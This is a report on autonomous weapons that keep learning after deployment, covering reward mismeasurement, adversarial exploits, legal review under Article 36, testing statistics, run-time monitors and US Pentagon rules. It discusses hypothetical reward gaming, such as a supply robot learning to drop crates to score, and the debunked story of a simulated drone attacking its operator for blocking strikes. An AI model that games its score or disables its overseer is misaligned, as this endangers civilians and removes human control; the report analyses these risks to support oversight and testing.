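The University of Oxford post takes its title from Gaak, a robot in a 2002 experiment with learning robots at a science centre in South Yorkshire. Left alone for fifteen minutes, Gaak moved along a barrier, found a gap and crossed a car park to the M1 motorway, where a motorist nearly hit it. The post treats the escape as proof that learning machines are unpredictable, but a robot with a fixed rule to follow walls could have done the same, and the account gives no evidence that Gaak's goals had changed. The post also doesn't explain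 how a change of sub-goals would lead to a change of goals.

Hide-and-seek partly supports the view that goals stay fixed, because the scoring rule was the same throughout and only the tactics changed. In CoinRun, the designers' reward was also fixed, but it did not determine what the agent would pursue once the coin had moved, so a fixed reward does not guarantee a fixed goal.

On-board learning adds another difficulty, because someone or something at the front has to award the points. Suppose the supply robot records a delivery whenever the weight on its back disappears. If it takes a rough track and the crates fall off after five minutes, it records 10 points minus half a point for travel, or 9.5, compared with 8 for a real delivery by the north road. If it keeps learning from these records, it will come to choose the rough track and scatter supplies in a field, even though the formula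 for its score has not changed.

This gives some support to the Oxford warning. Unloading the crates was a step towards supplying the soldiers, but it has replaced that purpose. However, the cause is a bad measurement, and the robot has not rejected its orders. An engineer could fix the problem by counting a delivery only when a soldier confirms it, if there is a radio link.

The two sides may also describe the same change differently. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that learns to attack the enemy's supplies and later attacks civilian bridges and power plants, because that also weakens the enemy. The weapon has changed only its method if its goal was to weaken the enemy, but it has a new goal if the original one was to stop military supplies. People near the power plant are in equal danger either way, so it is more useful to ask which targets and actions remain off limits whatever the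 weapon learns, and whether a separate program that does not learn enforces those limits.

### The simulated drone that attacked its operator

In 2023, newspapers around the world reported that an American military drone had attacked its operator in a simulation. The story came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. As Stratton and Kehrt retell it, the drone's task was to find and destroy targets, but a human operator made the final decision and sometimes refused permission. In their account, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from completing its task.

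No such simulation took place. An Air Force spokesperson told Task & Purpose that the department had not run one and that the story was a "hypothetical thought experiment". According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the society added a correction to its website on 2 June in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". The War Zone reported that he maintained the outcome was plausible and said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to know that.

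The story can illustrate an instrumental goal, like Russell's coffee robot. A drone scored only on destroyed targets would raise its score by disabling an operator who forbids some attacks. As with the supply robot's valley route, it could learn this in training only if the simulator allowed the action and the score penalised it too little. The story is not evidence that any real system has learned to do this.

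The food game, which OpenAI did run, was similar in that the hiders gained by disabling the seekers, who could lower their score. But the seekers were opponents with no authority over the hiders, so the game did not test whether agents would attack a supervisor.

### What carries over to combat

Robots at the front could not run nearly as many trials as a simulator can. At about 240 missions a day, the rate Zelensky reported for Ukraine's ground robots, 380 million attempts would take more than 4,000 years. A tactic as elaborate as box surfing is therefore far more likely to come from a simulator than from on-board learning at the front.

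Tactics that depend on a simulator's errors will also usually fail on real machines. No real drone can push a ramp through a solid wall. An army would probably discover this in the first field trials, and such tactics would more often be useless than dangerous. Box surfing, though, came from a rule the programmers wrote on purpose, and a combat simulator might contain a similar rule that is close enough to reality for the resulting tactic to pass a field trial.

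Wang and colleagues could play against KataGo as often as they liked and query its network directly. An enemy in war may lack these advantages, because he might first have to break a captured drone's encryption, and real encounters are slow and noisy. But the enemy may not need access to the software. The human expert learned the ring trick from records of games, and other players used it successfully against Go programs that the adversary had never trained on. Soldiers who watch the same model of weapon attack many times could learn its habits similarly.

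Good results against ordinary opponents are weak evidence of safety against an opponent looking for a fault, and this probably applies to weapons too. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had exploited the ring weakness. An army that tests a drone only against its own pilots' usual tactics could miss a fault of this kind. It would be more likely to find one if it also paid a separate team to use its own learning software to try to beat each new version before the enemy does.

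## Testing and legally reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

Before an army uses a new weapon, its lawyers are supposed to check that the weapon is legal, and its engineers are supposed to check that it works. Both checks cover only the weapon as it was when tested. If it later changes its own weights, or receives a new model every week, somebody has to decide how much of the old approval still applies. Legal writers have discussed this problem mostly for on-board learning, but much of it also applies to fleet retraining.

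### The duty to review new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The protocol is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the vast majority of states are party to it, according to *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty applies in peacetime as well as in war.

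The treaty leaves the review procedure to each state. *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023), a paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, found that only a handful of states are known to carry out reviews. The United States is not a party to the treaty but reviews its weapons anyway. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, an article by two US Army officers, American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category.

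One review of a rifle or a shell stays valid for years, because the weapon keeps working the same way. Reviewers can also leave aside most of the rules on choosing targets, because those rules bind the people who plan an attack. An autonomous weapon does part of the planners' work, such as telling soldiers from civilians, so its reviewers also have to judge whether it can follow those rules.

The duty covers "new" weapons, and states that carry out reviews generally count a modified weapon as new if the modification could matter legally. These states had in mind changes that people make, but according to the 2023 paper, nothing prevents them from including changes that a weapon makes to itself. It is harder to say when such a change has happened than when a gun barrel was replaced, because the weights in the weapon's software may shift a little after every mission. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*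 (2025) turns for guidance to reviews of cyber weapons, which also keep changing.

### Improving a behaviour and acquiring a new one

The 2023 paper separates learning that makes a weapon better at what it already does from learning that makes it do something else. In its example, a weapon that locates and shoots targets learns from experience to aim slightly ahead of a moving target. The weapon still locates and shoots targets, so the paper calls the change optimisation.

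That test alone would allow many changes, including some that endanger civilians. A weapon might also hit more often by waiting until a vehicle stops at a crowded junction. The paper therefore adds a legal condition that an improvement can skip a new review only if it does not raise the risk of unlawful behaviour. Designers could, for instance, prevent the weapon from learning to attack closer to civilians than the first review assumed, even if it would hit more targets there. Any learning that increases the risk to civilians, or changes the kind of risk they face, would go back to human reviewers.

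Article 36 might not cover the unarmed supply robot used as an example earlier, but the robot shows how the condition works. Suppose the robot learns to prefer a third road, which runs through an inhabited village that the enemy rarely shells. It still delivers supplies, arrives more often, and never leaves the permitted roads. But it may now draw fire towards the villagers, so under the paper's condition the change needs a review. The robot's score takes no account of the villagers, so somebody has to look at where the road goes to notice the problem.

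The paper also assumes that a weapon's goals stay fixed while its methods improve. That is hard to take for granted, given that the CoinRun agent ran past its coin.

The legal scholar W. H. Boothby, whom the paper quotes, would accept a weapon that learns to detect civilians more reliably, but not one that learns to loosen limits based on the law. For cases in between, he wants every possible outcome of the learning tested. But a single update can make a weapon better at recognising some protected people or objects and worse at recognising others. Suppose testers show a model 50 farmers and 50 ambulances. The old version fails to recognise 10 farmers and 1 ambulance as protected, and the new version fails on 2 farmers and 5 ambulances. The new version makes 7 mistakes instead of 11, but it is five times as likely to miss an ambulance.

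### Why advance review may be infeasible

On a plain reading, Article 36 requires the review before the weapon enters service. Reviewers of a learning weapon would then have to foresee what it might encounter, how its software would change in response, and whether each change would be lawful. According to the 2023 paper, this may be technically infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

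The supply robot with two roads is one of those exceptions. Its weights can take any number of values, but the robot can only go north or south. Reviewers can examine both roads in advance, so it does not matter which one the robot learns to take. Suppose the robot could also learn twenty separate habits, such as whether to stop at junctions or drive with its lights off. These combine in about a million (2²⁰) ways. A reviewer who spent one minute on each combination, day and night, would need about two years, and would still not have considered the enemy's reactions or the order in which the robot might adopt the habits.

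Many legal writers therefore favour reviewing these weapons repeatedly after deployment. Vestner and Rossi propose a version that the paper treats as typical. Under their proposal, a state certifies the weapon for a limited set of situations and admits that the testing is incomplete. Developers then monitor the weapon in use and report to regulators, who can reassess it.

Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from being used at all. If reviewers look at a learned behaviour only after the weapon has adopted it, the weapon may already have fought in a way nobody had approved. According to the paper, each review must therefore cover the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next review. Later reviews are lawful only within that limit, which depends on how much legal risk the learning creates. By that reasoning, a weapon that learns only how far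 ahead of a vehicle to aim could go longer between reviews than one that learns whom to treat as a fighter.

Designers therefore have to match the speed of learning to the review schedule. With on-board learning, the supply robot turned south after three shelled trips, or less than two days, so a weekly review could come too late. Suppose the designers allow its estimate for the north road to fall by no more than 0.1 points a trip. The estimate then takes 20 shelled trips to fall from 8 to 6, where it equals the estimate for the south road. After one week and 14 trips, reviewers find that it is 6.6, see that the robot could turn south before their next visit, and examine the south road in time. But the robot also drives into shellfire for ten days, when it could have stopped after two.

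The paper lists further difficulties with such reviews in a war. Reviewers may be unable to reach weapons at the front, and few people have the necessary skills. If every machine learns from its own missions, fifty robots may need fifty separate reviews. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggested that a weapon could report its own changes, so that users know when it needs another review. That would reduce the workload, but somebody must first define which changes the weapon should report.

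### How many clean trials a claim needs

A reviewer who wants to know whether a weapon obeys a rule usually depends on test results, and rare failures take many tests to rule out. Suppose a weapon fails in a share p of its trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When testers see n successes and no failures, they can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would have made this result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they cannot reject comes from

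(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 in total if one fails.

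Allowing one failure in 1,000 attacks is not an especially strict standard, because a fleet that made 240 attacks a day would have a failure about every four days.

An army that freezes its model has to run the 3,000 trials only once. If it installs a new model every week and each update voids the earlier evidence, it needs 3,000 trials a week, or about 430 a day. On-board learning makes testing even harder, because the weights may change after every mission and no version lasts long enough for a second trial.

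The figure also assumes that conditions vary from trial to trial. If the army runs 300 trials at each of ten sites, trials at the same site share terrain and light, so the earlier correction for runs on the same road applies. With a correlation of only 0.01 between trials at the same site, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 750 independent ones, and the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 250.

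A low average failure rate can also hide a high rate in rare situations. Suppose 1 per cent of the trials, or 30, involve civilians in a particular kind of local dress. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the weapon fails on such people less than about 10 per cent of the time. To learn more, testers have to identify that group in advance and test the weapon on it separately.

### When earlier evidence carries over

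In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) argues that concerns about changed weights invalidating a review are often overstated, because altering individual weights does not fundamentally change how an algorithm behaves. Testers still have to show that this holds for their update.

Testers can compare the new model directly with the old one. Whenever the new model fails, either the old model fails too or the two models give different answers. The new model's failure rate therefore cannot exceed the old model's failure rate plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose the old model passed all of its 3,000 trials, which gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the testers then run both models on 3,000 fresh recordings and find no disagreement, they can be equally confident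 that the disagreement rate is below 1 in 1,000. Together, these results give at least 90 per cent confidence that the new model's failure rate is below 2 in 1,000. A computer can process the recordings in minutes or hours, far less time than another 3,000 field trials would take.

The recordings must resemble current conditions at the front, and they must not come from the data used to train the new model, or the agreement will look better than it is. Some disagreement is expected, because an army retrains a model to change some of its answers. If the two versions disagree on 100 of the 3,000 recordings, people have to examine those cases, and the simple bound is no longer very informative.

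Testing on recorded data works best for recognition, because the model's output does not change the pictures it is tested on. When a model chooses actions, its first choice that differs from the recorded one takes the robot somewhere the recording does not show. If the old robot went north and the new one turns south, the rest of the recording is useless, and the testers need a simulator or a real drive.

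Evidence about one part of a weapon can also remain valid when another part changes. In a drone built like Scaleout's, a new recognition model does not alter the steering program, so tests of how accurately the drone follows a given path should still hold. However, tests of which target it attacks may no longer be valid, as the earlier radar vehicle example showed.

### Limits on what can change

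The simplest limit is version approval, in which a person must accept each new model before it controls a machine. This fits fleet retraining well, but it works with on-board learning only if the machine trains a copy of its model and keeps using the old weights until the copy is approved. Approval cannot catch a fault that the tests do not trigger, and a tired or hurried approver may accept any model that passes them.

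If a fault appears later, operators can restore the previous version on machines still in radio contact. But this cannot undo an attack, and it brings back the weakness that led to the update. For example, an operator whose new model mistakes tractors for tanks might have to go back to one that cannot detect tanks under camouflage nets.

Designers can also set bounds on the learning itself. Bounds on the weights are easy to enforce but hard to interpret, since a small change in a weight can change which of two targets the weapon chooses. A reviewer can understand bounds on actions, such as a permitted area, a time limit or a list of roads, but these cannot prevent a bad choice that they allow. For example, the supply robot could still pick the permitted road through the village.

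Once a weapon is in service, its operators can monitor its accuracy for drift. Suppose a weapon that makes 100 attacks a day normally fails once in 1,000 attacks, and its operators raise an alarm whenever it fails twice in one day. False alarms would come about twice a year. If the failure rate rises to 1 in 100, the alarm goes off on about one day in four, so the weapon fails about four times, on average, before the operators are warned. This assumes that people learn of every failure the day it happens, but at the front they may not know for weeks whom a drone has killed. Software can instead flag low-confidence detections, which needs no reports from the ground, but it will miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

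Some designers want the weapon to detect when it has reached its limits. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a 2012 US policy under which a weapon that cannot carry out an attack as its operators intended should stop or request further instructions from them. This helps only when the weapon can detect that something is wrong. The network in KataGo, a Go-playing program, often could not detect the danger until just before it lost its ring of stones.

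### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a separate program, simpler than the learned policy, monitors the machine and takes over at a set limit. Suppose the supply robot must not enter a minefield. It drives at 5 metres a second and needs 10 metres to stop, and the monitoring program checks its position twice a second. Because the robot can travel 2.5 metres between checks, the program must brake whenever it finds the robot within 12.5 metres of the edge. If the brakes and position readings work, the robot stays out of the minefield whatever its policy has learned.

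The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16 fighters since 2014. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until the last moment to avoid interrupting ordinary low flying. The system was built for human pilots who lose consciousness or lose track of their height, but the same check could protect an aircraft flown by a learned policy, because it depends only on where the aircraft is heading.

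The monitoring program is appealing largely because it reduces the testing required. It does not learn, so engineers can test it thoroughly once, and the results remain valid after every update to the policy. In a 2018 passage quoted in the 2023 paper, a Pentagon office recommended that designers of highly adaptive systems build in such a constraint early.

Run-time assurance works only for limits that a simple program can measure, such as height, speed and position. A program that could reliably judge whether a person in a doorway is a civilian would probably need a learned recognition model of its own, with the same problems as the model it supervises. The F-16 system will keep an aircraft from hitting a hill but not from attacking the wrong house. An enemy who falsifies satellite navigation signals could also make the supply robot's monitor brake in the wrong place.

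### Updates within hours

At a symposium in May 2025, military lawyers and engineers discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them, and the weapons' owners respond with a software update, perhaps within hours. In a Lieber Institute article on the discussion, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough ask when such retraining requires a new legal review. They think the US Army's central review office cannot keep up with that pace.

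Under one proposal, legal advisers in fighting units would carry out the first review, and final approval would move up the chain of command as the weapon matures. A regional headquarters could also approve changes to a basic system that the central office has already reviewed. The proposal also calls for a fast-track board that uses AI to sort urgent cases, and a clearer definition of a substantial modification.

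These changes would shorten the wait for legal approval, but the lawyers would still need evidence to base it on. Running 3,000 trials in six hours means one about every seven seconds. Testers could easily do that with recorded pictures, but they could not do it with real vehicles on a test range. The proposal is therefore more plausible for recognition than for tactics.

A model that has learned to accept tyres as part of a tank may start to mistake lorries carrying tyres, or farm trailers weighed down with them, for tanks. A test on tanks alone would miss this. Under the 2023 paper's condition, the update needs a new legal review if it increases that risk. A unit's legal adviser could ask for a test on civilian lorries within the hour, provided somebody has kept pictures of them. But the adviser would be working beside a commander who wants the update immediately, and might find it harder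 to refuse than reviewers in a distant office would.

### Faults that were there from the start

Kwik mainly argues that many accidents would still happen even if a model were frozen or reviewed again after every change. In one invented case, drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern on traditional clothing, seen from a certain angle, confuses their software. The army had tested the drones on regional clothing but not from that angle. In the other, officers ask a large language model for advice on targets. Their wording shows that they are in a hurry, and the model begins to favour speed over accuracy in response.

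Neither system changed after its review, so a rule that requires a new review after each modification would not apply. People had learned something that was already true of the system, which Kwik calls an epistemic transformation. Testing would not reliably have found the fault. If the pattern and angle occur together once in 10,000 sightings, 3,000 trials have a 74 per cent chance of missing the combination. Drones that observe 2,000 people a day would encounter it about once every five days.

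He therefore proposes that states treat every approval as provisional, collect data on a weapon's use without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval when they learn something new. He expects a formal review to take longer than the month in his examples, so commanders would have to act on early reports themselves.

Whether troops notice that their drones have wrongly learned to treat clothing as a sign of a target depends on whether units share their reports. Suppose people in traditional dress make up 20 per cent of those the drones observe. A platoon whose drone mistakenly kills one such person learns little, because an error unrelated to clothing would hit someone in traditional dress one time in five. If five platoons each report one mistaken killing and all five victims wore traditional dress, the chance of that happening through errors unrelated to clothing is 0.2⁵, or about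 0.03 per cent.

Kwik would then accept a commander's decision to stop using the drones, to use them only where no local civilians are present, or to keep them for defence against counterattacks. He would not accept a decision to fly them as usual after checking that nobody is wearing the distinctive clothing, because the reports show that local civilians are in danger but do not establish that clothing is the reason.

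Kwik acknowledges that his proposal is not binding law. It also requires a lot of resources, because tracking civilian harm after every attack takes surveillance aircraft and staff away from other tasks. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan which found that American assessments after attacks were often incomplete and focused on whether the target had been destroyed. The proposal also leaves civilians at risk, because the system's hidden faults are discovered through the people it harms first. He accepts that some first accidents are unavoidable and aims to prevent repeats. That is reasonable for faults that nobody could have found, but it gives an army a reason to test less if it can describe a predictable failure as a first accident.

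### Who could have foreseen the attack

Legal responsibility depends partly on what people knew or should have known, and both can be harder to establish when a weapon learns. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines an autonomous weapon in street fighting in Sana'a. It had earlier fought in the Caucasus, where snipers often used houses with certain features, so it misidentifies a similar house as a sniper's nest and fires at it, killing ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that glare from a glass building made the house a poor position for a sniper.

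A commander is criminally responsible for such an attack only if he knew or should have known that it was likely. The officers in Scherer's story had given similar orders many times without trouble. Scherer says they would have needed to know both how this type of weapon learns and what this particular machine had learned on its earlier missions. A soldier who has trained on one howitzer can operate any other of the same type, but a learning weapon's history makes it different from others of its type. He concludes that the existing rules on command responsibility need to be replaced or heavily amended.

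His objection is strongest for on-board learning. With fleet retraining, every machine runs the same numbered version, so an officer can read one set of test results for all of them. The mistake in Sana'a could also happen with a frozen model trained on pictures from the Caucasus, but then the designers and the officers who sent it to Yemen might reasonably have expected trouble in an unfamiliar city. A state can also be responsible for an unlawful attack even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

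*Algorithmic fog of war* argues that using a completely opaque model could itself violate the law, because people can't foresee what such a weapon will do or explain afterwards what it did. It calls on states to build in some way of interpreting the model when they develop it.

Keeping records of a weapon's errors can restore some foreseeability. Once five platoons have reported the same error, a commander who sends the drones out again can no longer call a death from that error unforeseeable. But Kwik also notes that a commander who did not know of a risk lacks the guilty mind needed for a criminal conviction, even if the risk was technically knowable. An army that collects no reports may therefore protect its officers from blame. Requiring armies to keep and share these records would remove that protection.

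### Whether a person should approve each attack

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that requiring a person to approve each attack, as many writers propose for unpredictable weapons, could make compliance with the law worse. The law requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians, and Hua treats human control as a means to that end. A learning weapon might process far more information than its supervisor and find a less harmful plan that looks wrong to a person. The supervisor would then override it and choose a familiar option that kills more people.

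Hua's example appears to contain a wording error. In it, a weapon plans an attack that would kill ten civilians, and a person switches to a target that "in fact leads to less than ten". That would make the person right, so Hua presumably meant more than ten.

Still, whether human approval protects civilians depends on the error rates of both the weapon and the supervisor. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 of a weapon's 100 planned attacks are unlawful. A supervisor stops 4 of them but redirects some lawful attacks and makes 3 of those unlawful, which leaves 4 unlawful attacks instead of 5. If the weapon improves until only 2 of its 100 planned attacks are unlawful, and the supervisor stops 1 of them but still makes 3 lawful attacks unlawful, supervision raises the number of unlawful attacks from 2 to 4.

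Instead of approval, Hua adopts a standard from the lawyer Alan Schuller, under which people must be able to predict with reasonable confidence that the weapon will comply with the law. Hua adds that designers should make compliance as likely as is feasible, rather than just reasonably likely. Hua also says they should test the weapon with different operators, since some people trust a machine too much and others intervene because its plans look strange. This advice is useful for any supervised weapon, including one that no longer learns.

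Hua's evidence that machines could make better targeting decisions comes largely from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but nobody can score an attack's effect on civilians as clearly. The program also finished learning before its matches, so its success is weak evidence about weapons that keep learning in service. KataGo, which learned in a similar way, later lost to an opponent that a novice could beat. The ICRC, by contrast, is concerned that more complex AI will make the effects of autonomous weapons harder to predict.

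Applying Hua's standard also requires evidence that goes out of date as the weapon keeps learning. Testers need about 585 trials of each version to tell an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent, by the formula used earlier to compare two roads. In the example above, a supervisor does harm at one of these rates and helps at the other. If the weapon changes before the testers finish, they cannot say whether its supervisor helps or does harm.

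## Government rules on weapons that change after approval

Article 36 does not bind the United States, but the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is one of the more detailed public rules on when a changed weapon needs another check. It requires new tests after any change to a weapon and new approval by senior officials after a large change. Both requirements are easier to apply to a model that engineers have retrained than to one that has changed itself.

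An invented weapon makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose an army has approved an armed ground robot that searches open country for tanks and attacks them without asking an operator. Three changes follow:

- the detector update: engineers retrain the recognition model so that it finds tanks under a new kind of net
- the river route: engineers retrain the fleet's policy on combat records, and all the robots start to approach along a river instead of a road
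- the junction tactic: during a mission, one robot learns on board to wait near a road junction until a tank slows down

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons uses the broad terms "AI capabilities" and "autonomy algorithms", so its rules on changes cover hand-written software as well as trained models. It does not mention machine learning or weapons that learn in service.

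Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Both times, two of the three are the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the third is another under secretary. A modified weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the approved ones, "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved".

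Whether the detector update needs further review depends on how broadly officials worded the first approval. If they approved the robot for use against tanks under any ordinary camouflage, the new net makes no difference. If they approved it only against uncovered tanks, the net is a new countermeasure, and the robot probably needs two more senior reviews for an update that soldiers want within days. Military services therefore have a reason to ask for broad initial approvals, although officials then know less about what they are accepting.

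Testing has a lower threshold. After a weapon's initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate testing, under the direction of the Pentagon's chief of operational testing. The detector update therefore needs tests even if it never reaches the three senior officials. The tests must show that critical safety features still work. An emergency stop is clearly such a feature, but the directive does not specify whether the ability to tell a tank from a tractor is one too. It separately requires monitoring so that the services notice when a change calls for more tests to guard against unintended attacks.

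The directive also provides for frequent updates. Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before the weapon enters service, officials must verify that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough.

Taking the river route is a change of tactics, and the directive treats tactics mainly as written procedures for soldiers. Commanders must use each weapon in line with its testing, its training and those procedures. If the procedures describe an approach by road, a commander who sends out the retrained robots departs from the procedures, even if no new senior review is required. If the river runs through villages, the robots have also left the open country they were approved for, and a new senior review may be necessary. Tests of how well the robots detect tanks would not reveal this, so somebody has to compare the old and new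 routes on a map.

### A tactic learned after the last review

The directive is hard to apply to the junction tactic because senior reviews take place before a weapon enters service, and this robot is already at the front. If every change in the weights counts as a change to the system, the robot has to stop after each lesson until testers have examined it. Alternatively, officials could approve the learning program in advance, along with any tactic it learns within set limits. That would be more practical, but officials would have to foresee that a robot might wait at a junction, where there may be civilian traffic. The directive does not settle which interpretation is right.

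Some of its other requirements would still help. Tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", operators must be able to switch off a weapon that behaves in an unintended way, and a weapon must break off an attack that it cannot complete within the intended time and area. These would stop the junction tactic if the junction lay outside the permitted area, or if an operator saw the robot waiting there. They would not stop it if the junction lay inside the permitted area and the enemy was jamming the radio link.

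Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping many shortcomings of its 2012 predecessor, and noted that it repeats a list of possible causes of failure, including coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. Learning the wrong thing is not on the list, although the directive says the list is incomplete. The junction tactic might not count as a failure at first, because the robot would be hitting more tanks. It would clearly become one under the directive only when it caused attacks or civilian harm that the commander had not intended.

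Scharre (2023) noted that the Pentagon's 2023 directive softened its standard from measures that "ensure" a weapon works as anticipated to measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The new wording is also more realistic for weapons with learned software, since even 3,000 trials without a failure leave some doubt. But the directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence, so a service in a hurry could settle for far fewer than 3,000 trials.

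### Who decides that a change is substantial

The service that owns the weapon has to submit it for senior review. A working group of officials can advise on whether a review is necessary, but only if asked. The service therefore makes the first judgement about whether an update needs review, and it usually wants the update.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose each weekly update changes 2 per cent of the robot's decisions about what to attack, which looks minor compared with the previous version. If the changes are independent and none restores an earlier decision, about 41 per cent of the decisions (1 − 0.98²⁶) will have changed after half a year. The directive compares a modified weapon with the one officials approved, so the relevant figure is 41 per cent. To calculate it, the service must keep the approved version.

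Many weapons never need a senior review because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Ukrainian drones that steer themselves to a target chosen by a pilot would be semi-autonomous by this definition. If an update allowed such a drone to choose another vehicle after losing the first, the drone would no longer be exempt. Commanders may not make or use such a modification without approval.

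The deputy secretary of defense can also waive either or both of the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days and give its reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. If a weapon's model were updated weekly, four new models could reach the front before Congress learned of the waiver. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

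### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version; if it has not, the 2023 text still applies.

The memorandum requires government agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor that retrained the robots' detector would therefore need the government's approval to install the new model. The rule also covers the river route if a contractor did the retraining. It does not cover the junction tactic unless an enemy staged the events from which the robot learned, because the robot itself is neither a company nor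 an adversary.

The same administration has tried to stop companies from restricting how the military uses their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" and reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after it refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Under this policy, a supplier could do little to stop a new tactic it considered too dangerous, so the decision would rest with government reviewers.

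Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive's definitions while keeping its general approach. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon system, including programs that combine sensor data and decide what to strike. That change would matter if a program at headquarters, rather than the robots' own policy, had chosen the river route. No robot's weights would have changed, and the present directive excludes systems that are not weapons. Under the CSIS proposal, an update to the headquarters program could require a review.

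### Pressure for faster updates

Other American policies push towards quicker approval. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless "a material change creates new risk". Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon, and officials must give temporary approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy.

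The memo's rule on safety reviews is sensible for a launcher that another service has already tested, but it is harder to apply to a retrained model. Suppose an automatic gun that guards an airfield mistakes 1 light aircraft in 1,000 for a drone, and a retrained model mistakes 2. The risk has doubled, but a service could argue that it is not a new risk because it is the same kind as before. Guns of this type may also be exempt from the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 if an operator supervises them. The main remaining check would then be the testing that the directive requires after every change.

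A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September requires people to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also requires software teams to record the models, versions and important datasets that they used to generate or test software, much as Scaleout's Hellander proposed for drones. The instruction is about developers who use AI tools to write code, scripts and tests, so it probably does not apply to a robot that alters its own weights in the field.

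These rules depend on people monitoring the weapons after approval. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten military AI projects. Officials for three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered a small sample of more than 300 projects, including some at an early stage and some that were not weapons. Even so, a service that does not monitor a weapon cannot know whether its behaviour has changed enough to need new tests.

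The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an internal memo that lists "operationalize adaptation" as part of the command's approved mission. The quoted passage does not define adaptation, which could mean buying new designs faster, retraining models or letting weapons learn. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that a Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Such a command could test an update without waiting for another office, but it would be judging weapons it wanted to use.

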